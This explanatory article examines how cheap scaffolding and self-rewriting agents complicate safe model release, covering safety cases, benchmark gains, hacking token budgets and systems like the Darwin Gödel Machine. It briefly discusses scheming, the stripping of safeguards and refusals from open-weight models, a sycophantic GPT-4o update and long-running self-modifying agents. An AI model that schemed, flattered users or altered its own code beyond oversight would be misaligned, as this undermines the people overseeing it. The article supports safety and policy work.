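# Releasing AI models safely when scaffolding and self-revision are cheap

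## What does cheap scaffolding change about releasing a model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, which it learns to do by training on a large body of data. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine its output, and these stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks with little human help. After the release, other people connect the model to search engines and code interpreters, give it standing instructions and a memory, and run it in a loop until a task is done.

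A model's scaffold is the software around it. A better scaffold can make a model considerably more capable without changing its weights. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but a programmer may need only a few days to write a new scaffold, and some agents now rewrite their own. A developer who wants to release a model safely therefore has to judge what the model will be able to do with scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

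### Model, scaffold and agent

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders, and a programmer asks a model to fix the bug. Without tools, the model reads the faulty file and returns a corrected version. It cannot run the code, so if the fix breaks something else, nobody finds out until the programmer runs it.

A small program around the same model can copy the correction into the shop's code, run the automatic tests and feed any error messages back to the model, which can try again. This catches many mistakes that would otherwise have reached the programmer.

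Suppose, finally, that one of the shop's tests is "flaky", meaning it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the bug, so a good fix can look like a bad one. If the scaffold allows it, the model can write a short script that runs the suspect code in isolation, then save the script, which makes next week's bug easier too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) uses a similar ladder of scaffolds and the same kind of script as its illustration. It compares the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, because sharper tools let the same hands do more, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes them more dexterous.

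An agent is the model and the scaffold working together on a task over many steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a compact notation for this:

*A* = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (*p*, *m*, *T*, *g*)

θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which has four parts. In the shop example, *p* is the written instructions to the model, *m* is the memory that holds notes from earlier bugs, *T* is the set of tools, such as the test runner, and *g* is the control logic that determines when the agent retries or stops. The notation leaves out the agent's temporary working state, such as the latest error message or its plan for the next edit, because the agent normally discards this when the task ends. The saved script is part of Σ because it outlasts the task.

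Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes a narrower sense of "harness" that covers only the control loop, which is the code that prompts the model, carries out the actions it requests and ends the run. *SIA* (2026), which describes a self-improving system, uses both words for every part of the agent except the weights. This broad sense is more useful for release decisions because changing any of those parts can change what the agent can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes autonomy part of the definition of an agent, which must plan, adapt over several steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The bare model that returns a corrected file is not an agent under this definition.

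No one can measure an agent's ability from the weights alone. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it, a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together.

### Four ways to get more out of the same model

Discussions of self-improving AI often lump together changes that have quite different consequences for safety.

The simplest method is to make more attempts within a fixed scaffold. If an agent fixes a given bug with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Testers call this measure pass@k. An agent that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out one that works, and in the shop the tests do this.

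In self-revision, the agent repeatedly corrects its previous draft. Only the draft and the working state change, while the tools and instructions stay the same.

An agent that rewrites its scaffold makes a lasting change to its own instructions, tools, memory or control logic. Coding agents are well placed to do this because the scaffold is itself code. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the agent edits its scaffold, a repository of source code, while the language model stays fixed.

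Changing the weights means further training, usually fine-tuning on chosen examples or rewards. This tends to be slower and more expensive than changing the scaffold, and it affects the model's behaviour in every setting.

Self-revision is hard to separate from rewriting the scaffold in practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about the code, but running it is much like acquiring a new tool. The distinction still matters to anyone who wants to keep track of a released model, because different people can make each kind of change.

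| Change | What is different afterwards | Who can do it with a hosted model | Who can do it with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Only the number of tries | Any customer, within price and usage limits | Anyone with the hardware to run it |
| Self-revision | The draft and working state for one task | Any customer, within the same limits | Anyone with the hardware |
| Rewriting the scaffold | Instructions, tools, memory or control logic, kept for later tasks | Any customer who builds a scaffold, or whose agent does | Anyone with the hardware |
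| Changing the weights | The model itself | The developer, and customers to whom it offers fine-tuning | Anyone with the hardware and the skill |

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Customers send requests and receive replies but never hold the weights, so the developer decides who may alter them. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, for instance, describes an OpenAI service that shifts a model's weights towards answers that score well on a customer's own grading program. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it could no longer start as of May 2026, and active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. A developer has no comparable way to shut off scaffolding, because a customer's scaffold usually runs on the customer's own computers and the developer sees only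 the requests it sends.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and make all four changes. *SIA*, for example, updates both the scaffold and the weights of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also switch off any filter that comes with such a model, and that the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its hosted GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b on other people's machines.

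### The release problem

Before release, the developer tests the new weights θ with the best scaffold its testers have, Σ_test, or with a handful of scaffolds at most. After release, users run θ with thousands of others, and some of the ones that matter most did not exist when the developer decided to release the model. The test measures the ability of (θ, Σ_test), but the risk depends on the ability of (θ, Σ), where Σ is the best scaffold any user finds before the developer next assesses the model. If users can also obtain Σ_test, or something as good, the ability of (θ, Σ) is at least as high as the test result and can be a good deal higher.

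Testers try to narrow that gap through elicitation, which means prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model to bring out the most it can do. Asking a bare model questions is a poor substitute, and this is the central objection that *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) raises to such tests. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, argues that testers should push a model to its limits before release because users will inevitably try to make it more powerful afterwards.

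The same article suggests that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications, and that early hopes that scaffolding alone would lead quickly to human-level AI were not met. If that holds generally, there is less reason to worry, because a competent test team will already be close to the best that users can achieve. But the article also notes that specialised scaffolds have produced very impressive results in narrow areas. The abilities that worry developers most, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, are narrow areas, so evidence about typical scaffolds on typical tasks offers little reassurance about them.

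Companies that build on a model have the opposite problem from its developer, because they know the scaffold but not the weights. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They conclude that such a customer would benefit from a safety argument about the model alone, which it could include in an argument about its own system, but that developers do not currently supply one.

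### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

Engineers in several industries justify a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and describes four kinds of argument. The two that apply most directly to scaffolds are that the model is unable to cause the harm, and that it is able to but control measures prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) draws the same distinction for misuse.

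An inability argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker. The team works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted its use, then designs proxy tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, the developer infers that it also cannot do the real tasks they stand in for. Google DeepMind used this type of argument to claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument was that such harm would require the model to have both the stealth of the best humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicated it lacked at least one of these.

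Scaffolds are a weak point in any such argument. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. The developer must therefore argue either that scaffolds will not improve enough while the model is in use to make it dangerous, or that someone can watch for improvements and reassess the model in time.

Cheaper scaffolding can make a model more likely to pass a capability threshold after testing, as an invented example shows. A developer has 100 hacking tasks and requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50 of them. Its new model solves 30 in the best scaffold the testers could build. Suppose that each serious effort to build a better scaffold has a one in a thousand chance of getting the model past 50. If each effort takes a team of specialists several months, perhaps ten will happen before the next assessment, and the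 chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If an agent can rewrite its own scaffold over a weekend for a few hundred dollars, there might be 5,000 efforts, and the chance rises to over 99%, even though the model and its test score are the same.

The arithmetic overstates the chance that someone succeeds, because real efforts are not independent. People copy one another's scaffolds and run into the same weaknesses in the weights. There may also be no scaffold that could get this model to 50, in which case 5,000 attempts would fail as surely as ten. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that fixed weights impose such a ceiling, but they state that this is an assumption and that nobody has measured the ceiling. A developer who relies on the model's inability needs evidence of where the ceiling lies, and a score of 30 with today's scaffold is only indirect evidence. Monitoring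 improvements is also harder, because a user who builds a much better scaffold for hacking has every reason to keep it secret.

A developer can instead assume that the model can do the harm, or soon will be able to, and rest its safety case on safeguards such as refusals, automatic filters, access limits and monitoring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a case for a model whose abilities are already too dangerous for its developer to argue that it can't do the harm. The paper's imaginary developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and replies), checks customers' identities, bans repeat offenders and pays people who report ways around the defences. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful answers anyway, and the developer compares that time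 with how long a would-be attacker is likely to persist. The developer also commits to correcting any rise in risk within about a month, so its estimates have to hold at least that far ahead.

In the hacking example, this argument does not depend on whether the model solves 30 tasks or 55. If the model is hosted, all 5,000 scaffolds have to send their requests through the developer's servers, where the classifiers and bans apply. The safeguards then have to withstand users whose agents can also automate the search for ways around them. If the weights are open, users can remove the external safeguards and train away the refusals, so the developer must rely mostly on the argument that the model is incapable of the harm, which cheap scaffolding weakens.

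Developers can stage a release, giving access to a few vetted users first and widening it as evidence and safeguards improve. Casper and colleagues think staging can be useful for open-weight models too. A period of partial access lets the developer watch for unexpected uses, including better scaffolds, and change its plans before it permanently gives up control of the weights by publishing them.

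## How much can a scaffold add to a fixed model?

The developer in the hacking example had a model that solved 30 out of 100 tasks and needed to know whether some future scaffold could help it solve more than 50. Measurements on other models give a rough idea of how much scaffolds tend to add, but gains on different tests are hard to compare. If one scaffold adds 8 points on a mathematics test and another adds 10 on a coding test, we can't tell from the numbers alone which improvement is larger, or how either compares with training a bigger model.

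### Turning a benchmark gain into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as a given technique does.

One of their examples concerns a system that writes many answers to a mathematics problem and submits the one that a second model, the verifier, rates highest. Training the verifier to check every step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. With the old verifier, the model scored 52%, and a larger model with about 200 times the training compute scored 72%. So a 200-fold increase in compute was worth 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from the better verifier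 is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Each doubling adds about 2.6 points on this assumption, so 8 points takes about three doublings, or eight times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results and sorted the techniques into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- prompting, such as giving the model solved examples or asking it to reason step by step
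- scaffolding, in the narrow sense of programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice, where the system generates many answers and picks one
- data, meaning better material for fine-tuning

Most of the techniques in the paper improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training cost. Running costs often stayed the same, but a few techniques made each answer at least 100 times more expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collaborated on the paper, published a summary under the same title that describes the gains as "5 to 20x more compute at less than 1% the cost". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave policymakers a version of the estimate, with a typical gain of about five times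 for under 1% of the compute.

Very little of the range describes scaffolds, though people often quote it as if it did. The paper's summary table has three entries under scaffolding, and two have no estimate because there was too little data. The third is an agent called LATS, which explores possible solutions as branches of a tree, tests them and backs out of the bad ones. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at roughly ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute, at about 80 times the running cost. Many of the other estimates involve fine-tuning, so the model was not fixed.

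The unit also fails in two situations. The first is when extra training barely improves results on a test, because almost any technique then gets an enormous value. One of the paper's fitted estimates is 1,200,000, and the paper describes some of these figures as implausible. The second is when a bare model cannot do the task at all, which leaves nothing to compare. For example, no amount of training lets a model without tools run a program, and most of what agents do is of this kind.

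### What METR found in 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, measured the gains directly in March 2024. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes).

In METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5%, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. The final agent had better prompts and tools for browsing and editing files. At each step it generated eight possible actions, and a second copy of the model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. With these changes, the score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Two open-source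 agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work. It still expected "substantial headroom to remain", because its staff had limited access to the model, tried only some of the obvious techniques, and tested them on tasks that were not chosen for being dangerous.

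Developers finish this kind of training before they release a model, so the version they test already includes the jump from 5% to 30%. Outsiders using a hosted model are mostly limited to the second, smaller gain.

### Current models in different scaffolds

GPT-4 was a weak agent by present standards, and later studies disagree about how much scaffolds help its successors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models of similar ability. Their best example is SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in software projects. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, SEAL, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved from SEAL to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

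In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled comparisons by putting ten open-weight models into a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and a full product, OpenCode. They later added Claude Code for ProgramBench, a test where the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The Claude and GPT results below come from the collection by Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Hu and colleagues.

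| Fixed model | Test | Simpler scaffold | Fuller scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 69.7% (starting scaffold) | 77.0% (after an automated system revised it) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ProgramBench | 42.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 52.3% (Claude Code) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench | 45.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 52.8% (Claude Code) |
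| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Pro, 300 tasks | 33.7% (mini-SWE-agent) | 34.3% (OpenCode) |

Zhang and colleagues also cite much bigger differences from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models through common tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of coding tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. The lower scores came from HAL's generalist scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared specialist scaffolds with HAL's, warn that many of their results are entirely relative to that baseline. A 34-point gap mostly shows how far a poorly suited scaffold can hold a model back, so if a developer's testers already use a good coding scaffold, users are unlikely to gain another 34 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller differences, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking,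 on SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier relative of SWE-bench Pro.

In other comparisons the more elaborate scaffold added nothing. METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct has the model act, look at the result and act again, while Triframe has copies of the model advise on, propose and rate actions before each step. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit to 32 million barely changed its result.

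One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. The comparison did not include the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specially for Codex. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes its set of tasks as nearly saturated, so it would be hard to use the same tasks to compare scaffolds for today's stronger models.

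Opus 4.5 therefore did far better in Claude Code than in SEAL, but no better than in ReAct. The two studies used different tasks and different baselines, and the published figures aren't enough to determine which difference accounts for more of the discrepancy.

The strongest evidence against a large scaffold effect comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the coding test. Across 642 tasks, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had written that an experiment varying both models and scaffolds would refute their thesis if the model mattered more. This result seems to meet that condition, at least for coding, although it is debatable whether the models were close enough in ability for the result to count.

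Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. On a fixed budget, someone could make roughly twice as many attempts with Pi, so a scaffold can make a model more useful to an attacker even if it doesn't change the model's score.

### Hacking tests and the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a simple scaffold for much of its work on hacking. AISI's most informative experiments vary how many tokens the agent may use before it has to stop. This limit is part of the scaffold's control logic, and any user who pays for the tokens can raise it.

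AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing group Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Even at the higher limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI also tested agents on a simulated company network, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

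AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), reports the effect as a time horizon, this time for tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the best models' horizon at the lower limit was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. By this rough arithmetic, raising the limit today improves results about as much as a year of new models would at the lower limit.

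AISI cannot say exactly how much of this comes from the scaffold. The scaffold let agents summarise their earlier work, so long runs could continue after the model's context window had filled up. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the ability to use long runs well lies in the weights. A scaffold that allows long runs may therefore add little to one model but a lot to its successor.

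### Why the gains vary so much

Extra compute helps most when an agent can find out whether it has succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) ran six models in one simple scaffold with much larger compute budgets than usual. The average score rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only 0.3 points on both HealthBench, which grades medical answers, and SWE-bench Pro.

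The two small gains have different causes. Testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-bench Pro, so the usual budget already captured most of the benefit. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes this to weak feedback, since an agent cannot test its medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points when the model received no feedback and 25 when it learned whether each answer was right. Hacking provides similar feedback, because an agent can try an exploit and see whether it works.

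A more capable model can also gain either less or more from a scaffold, depending on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points for an older Qwen model to under 3 for the newest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models could consistently make use of the fuller scaffold. They argue that a complex scaffold makes up for a model's weaknesses on short, familiar repairs, but helps stronger models more on long, open-ended work. Shrinking gains on familiar tests are therefore poor evidence of how much a scaffold would help a somewhat more capable model with tasks that today's agents can barely do.

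Models of similar strength can also respond differently to the same change in scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents follow rules of conduct for banks. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The choice of scaffold had no detectable effect on a DeepSeek model.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on how well it fits the task. ReAct performed about as well as Claude Code on METR's tasks, but in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) it was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on simulated retail customer service. GPT-4o's score there ranged from 40% to 67%, though with 15 tasks that is a difference of only four tasks. Some of the largest gains come from scaffolds that handle part of the problem-solving in code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026),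 the strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini turned regularities in the test into code that computed answers by fixed rules. Such a scaffold could greatly raise the score on one test and be useless for other tasks.

### Gains that overlap and gains that fade

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining a technique worth five times the training compute with one worth four times would yield much less than a twentyfold gain, but they had too little data to check. One reason the combined gain could be smaller is that two techniques often fix the same failed attempts.

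Hu and colleagues have since tested a scaffold's components separately and together. With Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, a set of file-handling tools added 4.6 points by itself, and specialist subagents (copies of the model with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's) added 5.9. All five components together added 7.4, even though two of them lowered the score when used alone. One of those two, which compresses the agent's record of its earlier work, cut the text sent to the model by 54% but lowered the score by 4.9 points, apparently because it removed details the agent needed later. The full scaffold used only 16% more input tokens than the minimal one, compared with the 80-fold increase for LATS.

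Gains can also shrink from one generation of models to the next. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the advantage of the best outside scaffold over a minimal one on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when it raised the success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, shows the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2% to 77.6%. AISI says that models may need less help, but also that scores near the top of a test have less room to differ and that scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models.

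*PATS* (2026) isolates the first of these causes by measuring how much a fixed library of written skills helped a model as training went on. At step 10, the library raised the success rate by 49% relative to no scaffold. By step 40, the gain was 3.5%, because the model could do most of the work unaided.

Some gains from scaffolds are harder to train into a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training models to match a scaffolded "teacher" without the scaffold. Students of the same size as the teacher always fell short, while larger students and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If a conjecture in complexity theory holds (NL ⊈ TC⁰), a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model reasoning only briefly cannot. Advice in a prompt is therefore likely to lose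 its value once a model has learned it, while a scaffold that supplies extra computation may keep some of its advantage until the model is bigger or reasons for longer.

### Does the 2023 range still apply?

The range of 5 to 20 applies only loosely to a finished 2026 model, because several of the techniques behind it are now part of the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning was a prompting trick in 2023, and today's reasoning models do it by default. Training on human demonstrations and ratings, which the 2023 paper counts as an enhancement, was already standard practice by then. Applying the full range would count these gains twice.

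There is also no good way to update the figure, because the newer measurements are in points, hours and tokens. Converting them into training compute would require a family of similar models with known compute, all able to attempt the task without the scaffold.

The range still shows that cheap work after training can help as much as a several-fold increase in compute. The recent comparisons are a better guide to what a new general-purpose scaffold would add on ordinary coding tasks, and they mostly suggest a gain of 0 to 10 points if the testers' own scaffold was competent. For hacking, a developer should expect larger gains from users who can pay for long runs, and should measure its own model at several budgets before choosing a safety margin.

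Those figures come from published work, and most of the scaffolds compared are public products or research tools whose builders were not trying to break into anything. A skilled attacker could get a larger gain from a private scaffold built for one purpose, but none of these studies measures that.

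## Do agents that rewrite their own scaffold keep improving?

People wrote most of the scaffolds in those comparisons. A coding agent can also write its own, and an agent that has made itself a better programmer may write the next version better. If this effect is strong, the gains could compound, and a developer would learn little from a pre-release test about what the same weights could do a few months later. If it is weak, the improvement soon stops and a modest safety margin covers it.

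### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent, since even an obviously useful tool may confuse the model using it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system makes many versions of an agent without changing the language model, tries each one on programming tasks, and keeps the working versions as starting points for more.

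The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, which holds every working version so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement to the parent's code.
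3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on a weight,

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

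where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four children its weight is 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of a childless agent that solved only 30%. The system therefore favours good agents but keeps going back to neglected ones.

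After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of that went to testing, which cost about $350 for each version tried on 60 tasks.

Most of the improvements would be familiar to a software engineer. The agent added an editor that could show a few lines and replace a piece of text, a step that made several attempts and had a model choose the best, and a check that rejected any fix that changed only the tests. The best open-source agent that people had built around the same model, with results confirmed by others, solved 51% of the same tasks. The loop had improved a bare scaffold until it performed about as well as one built by engineers.

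Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. When the first agent did all the rewriting, rather than its improved versions, the score reached 39%. About 19 of the 30 points therefore came from an unimproved agent trying many changes, and the other 11 depended on better agents doing the rewriting. When each working version replaced the last instead of being added to an archive, the score reached only 23%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so anyone monitoring such a search for dangerous progress could easily dismiss a version that later turned out to be important.

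### What later systems changed

Several groups have since changed how the search chooses parents and edits. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* evaluates possible parents by their descendants' scores instead of their own, because a mediocre agent may still produce good descendants. Later papers often use it as the baseline.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent better evidence for each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on a single failed task, and the failure may have more to do with that task than with any general weakness. The Mendel version sometimes shows the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, so it can look for a common fault. At other times it shows how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. These records already exist, so the comparisons require no extra testing.

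The fixed model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. On 60 Polyglot tasks, its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% in about 40 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The Huxley method reached 77.9% from the same start with the same number of tests. On the full set of 225 exercises, the new scaffold scored 93.3%, above the published figure for GPT-5, a far larger model. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley method reached 73.3%. That 5-point lead is three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few repeat runs.

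#### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agent cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure into the same editable program as the part that solves tasks, so the agent can change both how it solves tasks and how it looks for improvements.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. It was more useful outside programming. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%. The 0% is misleading because the first agent answered in the wrong format. An existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 63%, is a fairer comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59% after people adapted its procedure to the task, and the difference between its score and the new system's was not statistically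 significant.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether an agent can get better at improving agents in general. They took improvers that had practised on paper reviews and robot control and had them produce agents that grade olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds the best agents scored 63%, while the unpractised improver typically made no progress. Transferring the improver without its old task-solver still gave 62%, so the benefit came from its greater skill at improving agents. During its earlier runs the improver had built a tool for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked.

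Practice seems to have sped up progress without raising the final level much. In longer runs of 200 rounds, agents descended from a practised improver reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the paper, its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The agents could not alter how the system tested them, and in the main experiments they could not alter how it chose parents for new agents.

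#### Leaving out the tests

Ren and colleagues removed the most expensive part of the loop by running no benchmark tasks until the whole process is over. Their system, ELITE, reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one in a separate copy. It throws out copies that fail simple checks, such as whether the program runs. The model then reads the code of the remaining copies and combines the changes that fit together into one new version.

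With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the fixed model, ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley methods started from the same score and reached 86.7% and 88.3%. ELITE took about 5 hours and $8, while the Darwin method took 43 hours and $45. The original Darwin run in 2025 cost $22,000, but it used a more expensive model and made 80 rewrites instead of about 25.

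ELITE's agent also gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, neither of which was used in the search. The Darwin method's agent lost about a point on each, so its 26.7-point gain on SWE-bench Pro was largely specific to the 60 tasks that guided its search. The original Darwin agent generalized better. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. That experiment used an older model and started from much lower scores, which may have left more general faults to fix.

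This kind of overfitting makes a benchmark gain less impressive, but it only partly eases concerns about misuse. An attacker who wants to break into one type of system can use copies of that system as the test, and doesn't need the scaffold to be good at anything else.

#### Months of rewriting, and the strongest models

Most of these experiments lasted a few days. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has been rewriting itself for months while doing ordinary work. The agent proposes a change to its own code, a panel of language models reviews it, and if accepted, the change becomes part of the program that handles the next task. When people told one copy, called Hope, that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it added a check for duplicates. Over the 161 days to August 6, 2026, Hope's records show 1,085 saved changes to its own code, or nearly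 seven a day. It spent $110,600 on models, including the cost of its conversations with about 3,600 people.

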